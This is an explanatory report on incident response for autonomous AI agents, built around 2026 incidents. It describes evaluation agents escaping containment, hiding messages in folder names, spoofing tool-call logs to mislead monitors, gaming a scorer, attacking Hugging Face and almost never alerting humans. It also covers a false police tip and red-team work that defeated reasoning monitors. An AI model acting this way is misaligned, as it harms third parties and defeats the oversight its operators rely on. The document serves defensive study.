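An operator can decide faster by making part of the decision beforehand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is mainly guidance for doing this. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The paper's ten voluntary practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

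The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the operator. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If small print in a customer's photo tells the refund agent to pay $450 for a $45 kettle, the agencies count the payment as instructed. If the agent inflates the refund to earn a good rating, the payment is uninstructed. The distinction is useful for later reports and statistics, but a responder may need hours to tell which case it is, so the shop should halt the payments first.

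Two of the practices bear directly on response time. Practice 1.6 asks for a policy that lays out responses to defined scenarios, together with "infrastructure for automated enforcement". Practice 1.7 asks for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agent activity rapidly. It gives no number of minutes, which is reasonable because the time to harm differs so much between actions. In the shop, such a policy might begin like this:

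| Scenario | Automatic response | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| A refund exceeds the order's price | Block that call | None, if the agent corrects the amount |
| Three refunds go to one card in a day | Hold payments to that card | A reviewer, within four hours |
| Somebody uses the decoy payment key | Remove the agent's payment access for 15 minutes | The employee on call |
| The monitor stops returning results | Hold all refunds | The engineer on call |

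While a monitor is down (the last row), the response time has no upper limit. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

Other practices limit the damage an agent can do before it is stopped. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their task requires, keeping a strict list of permitted network destinations, routing necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and wrong settings. They also recommend testing the controls before use, setting criteria and severity scores for incidents, and running drills.

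Drills are worth running because the slowest step may be one that nobody has measured. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which a security team detects misuse of a stolen credential, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. It recommends recording how long each decision took and whether containment stopped the attacker. The shop could inject a harmless fake refund once a quarter and measure every term in the inequality. AWS also recommends quarterly tests.

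Saul suggests preparing a decision tree around two questions: what the operator can isolate without breaking production, and what it would cost to do nothing. The answers give rough values for C and L. If these are written down beforehand, the employee handling the incident doesn't have to estimate them while the agent is still paying refunds.

### Pausing, preserving, revoking and searching

Killing the agent's process looks like the obvious way to contain it, and it does stop that one run. It leaves a good deal in place:

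- The agent's credentials still work, so anyone who has a copy can use them, and an automatic restart brings the agent back with the same permissions.
- Other agents, and any jobs that the agent scheduled, keep running.
- Payments that it has already submitted go ahead.
- Accounts, programs or messages that it created remain.
- The contents of its memory, which might explain what it was doing, are gone.

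AWS lists killing the process without revoking credentials as a common mistake. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop said isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can reach several tools and connected services.

A safer sequence has four steps.

1. Pause the run. The harness suspends the agent without ending its process and holds any actions still in its queue. The shop also asks the payment company to cancel what it can. Agents with the same model, instructions and tools may have the same fault, and the October practices recommend pausing similar agents too, as National Law Review reports.
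2. Preserve the evidence. The shop copies the agent's current memory, active sessions and pending operations to storage that the agent cannot reach. For agents in training or evaluation, the practices add the model's weights, its intermediate saved versions and the environment it ran in, as far as the investigation needs them.
3. Revoke the credentials. This covers the agent's own keys and every secret it may have read during the run.
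4. Look for what the agent left behind, and remove it.

Under AWS's guidance, most of this is automated. When an anomaly passes a set level of severity, software takes a snapshot of the agent, then blocks all its actions by attaching a deny policy to its role, the identity that carries its permissions. The software then broadcasts a quarantine event so that dependent systems switch to their fallbacks. The role is not deleted, so investigators can still examine what it allowed. AWS expects automatic isolation to take minutes, whereas an agent may keep operating for hours if a person has to quarantine it.

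AWS takes the snapshot before it revokes anything, because revocation can destroy sessions and pending work that an investigator wants to see. But if the agent is still running, a two-minute snapshot would cost the shop another £480 at £4 a second. Pausing the agent first avoids this choice. If the shop can't pause the agent, it should revoke the payment credential immediately and accept a less complete snapshot.

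Revoking an agent's credentials is also harder than it sounds, since the agent may hold several kinds. Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software, has added a button that lets administrators revoke the access users have granted to outside applications. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, the button does not revoke personal access tokens, build agents' tokens, browser sessions, or some of the grants to outside applications, and new grants made afterwards also work. If an administrator only presses the button, the agent may still have a working credential, so the shop needs the list of credentials that Saul recommends.

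Some of those credentials may belong to another company. TechRadar's contributor points out that practice 6.4 is for a laboratory to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If another company's agent has a token for the shop's systems, the shop has to revoke that token itself.

An intruder can also use one credential to create others. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes an attack on application identities connected to ConnectWise, which sells a cloud backup service. ConnectWise could disable its own connections to customers' systems, but it could not verify what the intruders had changed inside every system, so each customer had to search its own records. Microsoft found added credentials and changed permissions in some customers' systems. The attackers were people using an automated tool, but an agent with the same access could make the same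 changes.

TechRadar's contributor says to look for new outside applications with access, published software packages, changes to code repositories, automatic notifications sent to other systems, and notes for other agents. In the shop, notes may be the most likely of these. If the refund agent has saved "customers with photos always get ten times the price" in the file it shares with the supplier-payments agent, revoking its key will not remove that sentence, and the new refund agent will read it on its first run.

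### Before the agent starts again

Restarting too early can bring the fault back. The October practices recommend rebuilding the system from versions known to be clean, fixing or reporting the weakness the agent used, and checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. National Law Review also describes a test in which the operator replays the incident to confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it. AWS recommends that more than one person approve the restart.

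OpenAI followed much of this sequence in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and still did not contain its agents. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and command-running plugins that agents had installed in Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then started a rebuilt version, removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the weak points they had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed.

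OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within a day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. They also set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. A test that replayed the first incident would probably have passed, because the repairs had blocked the old route. But the agents still had a task that rewarded them for getting out and a service that connected them to the outside, so they looked for another route.

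A replay is therefore only a minimum test. Before restarting the agent, the operator should also ask what it was trying to achieve and whether it could do so another way. If the refund agent inflated refunds to earn good ratings, a limit on the refund amount will stop the $450 payments, but the agent may start sending store credit instead. The shop would have to change how it grades the agent, or at least extend the limit to everything of value the agent can give away. Until then, it can restart the agent with look-ups only and have staff issue the refunds.

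## How long detection took in the agent incidents of 2026

By the time OpenAI carried out an incomplete clean-up on 5 July 2026, its staff had noticed agents misusing Artifactory, its software-package service, at least three times. The breach of Hugging Face began six days later, and OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Nobody detected the agents during part of that period, and at other times people who noticed them misjudged what they saw or did not pass it on.

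### Three warnings before the breach

Agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory on 12 May, when one asked for a file that was missing from its task. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Detection therefore took about two weeks. The board stayed in use until July, so the most likely failure was in passing on what the team saw, though OpenAI does not say whether the team told its security staff.

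On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which ones respond. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the evening before. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must write working attacks on software with known weaknesses. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Detection was fast and the diagnosis was largely right, but the staff underrated what they had found, perhaps because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems and probing the wrong one did not look alarming.

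The third warning came by accident, when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The responders who restored it the next day found the administrator-level compromise, nine days after it began. Agents that used Artifactory less heavily might have kept their access for longer. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

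Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July. In those eleven days the agents built a new message board, attacked Hugging Face and forged a new administrator credential for Artifactory.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | Days from the breach on 11 July | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 46 before | Probably escalation |
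| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents | 14 before | Interpretation: the run continues |
| 5 July | An outage reveals the compromise of Artifactory | 6 before | Escalation: leaders do not learn about the message board |
| 8–18 July | No reported alert | 3 before to 7 after | Detection |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | 6 after | Interpretation: OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
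| 19 July | An alert leads to the agents again | 8 after | Speed: responders take over five hours to begin stopping the runs |

A more sensitive detector would have helped most between 8 and 18 July. On the three earlier dates, OpenAI already had enough evidence to stop the agents or at least investigate further.

### What METR found about the agents

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, used the new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days.

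Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. They wrote the messages as folder names in one of Artifactory's caches, which eventually contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages and pieces of files. METR roughly estimates that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Counting new entries per hour would probably have shown that something was wrong, if OpenAI had known how many to expect. A baseline learned in June would have been unreliable because agents were already misusing Artifactory then.

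Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret code that proves success, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated codes and received full marks, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen an excellent result.

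The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six cases of an agent briefly considering whether to alert humans. OpenAI could not have relied on one of these agents to report the others.

The attack had already shrunk by the time Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. If they had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack on 13 July.

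### Hugging Face's weekend

The breach at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The company uses language models to sort through its security records, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that several signals together revealed the attack. The detectors therefore worked, but the company responded slowly.

Two later accounts disagree about the reason. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the system combined the signals into a coherent alert but did not raise its severity or page the staff on call. noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, blames a lack of correlation between the signals. Both summarise the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Hugging Face's disclosure supports Hatagale's claim that the system combined the signals, and both accounts agree that the severity stayed too low. Hugging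 Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

By noze's figures, investigators recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from Saturday, 3,892 from Sunday and 1,130 from Monday. About 91% of these recovered actions took place over the weekend.

A faster page could have limited the damage but not prevented all of it. The agents first obtained secret settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday. They first ran a command of their own there at 16:07 and, according to noze, gained administrator access to several clusters of machines at 22:43. If the first command had triggered a page and a responder had cut off access within an hour, the agents would have lost access more than five hours before they reached the clusters, but the first credentials would already have leaked.

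Most of the agents' actions failed, so responders had to find the few successful ones among thousands. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of roughly 17,600 actions removed data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

Responders did not have the full list of actions during the weekend. Investigators reconstructed it from logs the agents had left in an outside sandbox, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The list is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show how much of that activity Hugging Face's own monitors recorded.

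Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test an open model they can run themselves before they need it.

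### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. It described an autonomous system that ran across many short-lived sandboxes and appeared to use a security-research harness, but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have made the connection, although the description fitted its evaluations quite well and the company had cleaned up after its own agents less than two weeks earlier.

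At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Starting at about 14:43, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 secrets. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. If OpenAI had stopped the runs within an hour, as its new time limits imply it should, it would have prevented that theft.

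The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes the irony that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim for help.

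Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for days. Hugging Face may not have been able to tell from the server's name who owned it, but OpenAI would have recognised the name at once. If Hugging Face had published a list of suspicious server names on 16 July, or shared it privately, OpenAI could have checked the list for its own. Publishing such names can alert an attacker, so it would be safer for security teams to share them privately.

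OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It reported that all workloads with that family of models were shut down by 23 July, but then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

### Would OpenAI's present monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July, about 52 hours after the agents reached the internet.

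A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had many opportunities to detect them. Their reasoning was often explicit, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". There were also many agents. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of recognising each of the first 53 agents on the board, and these chances were independent, it would miss all of them with a probability of 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%. The chances would not be independent, however, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and a monitor that failed to flag one might fail to flag the rest.

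OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system on recorded runs from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and auto-review is separate from the monitor that would have sent the page.

The claim about the monitor is harder to assess. OpenAI made it in hindsight, and acknowledges that hindsight has helped it find such behaviour in old records. It gives no false positive rate with the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every agent in a hacking test would also have caught the attack, but it would have raised too many false alarms for staff to keep reading its alerts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have received 200 false alarms. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

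The records that a monitor would read may also be unreliable. OpenAI reports that the agents' attempts to falsify their tool calls never affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts that OpenAI supplied to METR contained false entries. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's report can be correct only if its monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The false entries probably would not have hidden the attack, because they were small tests and the agents' preparations for them remained visible.

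A model can be unreliable at detection even when it reviews an incident afterwards. METR's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, but the model's search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had started the message board.

In October, METR published a more direct test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found a number of new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. The OpenAI result suggests that agents trying to avoid a monitor of their reasoning might succeed. It does not refute the claim about July, since those agents were not trying to do so.

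Paging staff would also have been useless if they had responded as they did on 27 June, when they investigated a real alert and let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses this by making doubt alone enough to pause a run. If OpenAI had followed this rule in June, and restarted the run only after closing the message board, it might have prevented the breach with the monitor it already had.

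A convincing test would replay the recorded runs, together with ordinary ones, through the monitor. Hatagale proposes a similar test for other companies' defences, which would measure which of the attacker's actions first triggers an alert and whether legitimate work triggers one too. OpenAI could publish when the monitor first paged someone and how many false alarms it raised. To limit the effect of hindsight, it should also test the monitor on attacks its developers have not seen.

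### Other incidents

Other companies' agents have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each entered the systems of three organisations. For two further incidents, there are dates to set beside those of the Hugging Face breach:

| Incident | First action | Recognised | Those affected told | Days from first action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 9 |
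| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 |
| Attempt to get around a refusal by Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Not at first: monitoring classed it as routine | 10 September | 84 |

Hugging Face noticed its breach a week before anyone suspected OpenAI's agents, so the nine-day delay was OpenAI's, not Hugging Face's. The damage was also large enough to attract attention, whereas a false tip may look like any other to the police, and a single odd request to a government website is easy to overlook.

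In the police case, 72 of the 81 days passed before anybody recognised what the agent had done, and it took another nine for the police to hear about it. Better detection could have removed most of the delay. In the Medicare case, however, a monitor had already examined the behaviour. A more complete log would not have helped if the monitor still classified a second attempt after a refusal as normal.

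An outsider can also stop an agent without detecting it. During a test by AISI, an agent submitted code to a software project, and the project's maintainer refused the code. Maintainers reject a lot of code for ordinary reasons, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that the maintainer suspects an agent, and the agent's operator cannot conclude from it alone that anything is wrong. The operator could still treat refusals by outsiders as a reason to review the agent's run.

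### Disclosure takes longer than detection

Manifold Security, a security vendor, has recorded 59 agent incidents, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and public disclosure. As a vendor, it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. METR, for example, had documented 44, according to The Decoder.

Disclosure delay includes the time to detect an incident, investigate it and decide what to publish, so the median delay doesn't separate slow detection from slow disclosure. A company that detects an agent's action after two days and spends 68 days investigating has the same 70-day delay in the ledger as a company that detects one after 69 days and publishes the next day, even though the first needs a faster disclosure process and the second needs a better detector.

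Detection time also depends on which action is counted as the first. OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach nine days after the breach began and 69 days after the first message on the original board. Either figure is defensible if its starting point is stated.

The ledger may also understate the typical delay. It includes only disclosed incidents, so one that began 30 days before Manifold last updated the ledger appears only if somebody disclosed it within those 30 days. Slower disclosures of recent incidents will be added later and may raise the median even if companies do not become slower. But minor incidents that companies detect and fix on the same day may never become public, which would make the median too high as a measure of detection in general.

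### Legal deadlines

Laws in the EU, California and New York set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. In each case the clock starts when the company knows about the incident:

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the incident | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
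| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company learns of the incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

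The EU postponement comes from a package of amendments that entered into force in July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the New York date.

These deadlines can shorten the time between detection and disclosure, but they do little to make detection faster, because the clock starts only when someone recognises the agent's action. If New York's 72-hour limit had covered the false police tip and required notice to the police, it would have run from 28 September to 1 October. The police would then have heard 75 days after the tip instead of 81.

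It can also be unclear when a company becomes aware. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see its significance in July. If the time limit in a law starts only when senior staff know, poor escalation delays the deadline. Starting it when any responder knows would avoid this, but that responder may have noticed only a small part of a larger incident.

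Many incidents do not qualify under California's law. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false police tip would probably not meet either standard.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it no reason to look harder for incidents, and a company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report. Other duties can counter this, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems monitor them after sale, though the postponement affects those systems too. Regulators could also require every incident report to give the date of the agent's first known harmful action and the date somebody recognised it. They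 could then compare companies' detection delays, as GovAI has recommended for internal monitoring, and ask why one detection took 72 days.
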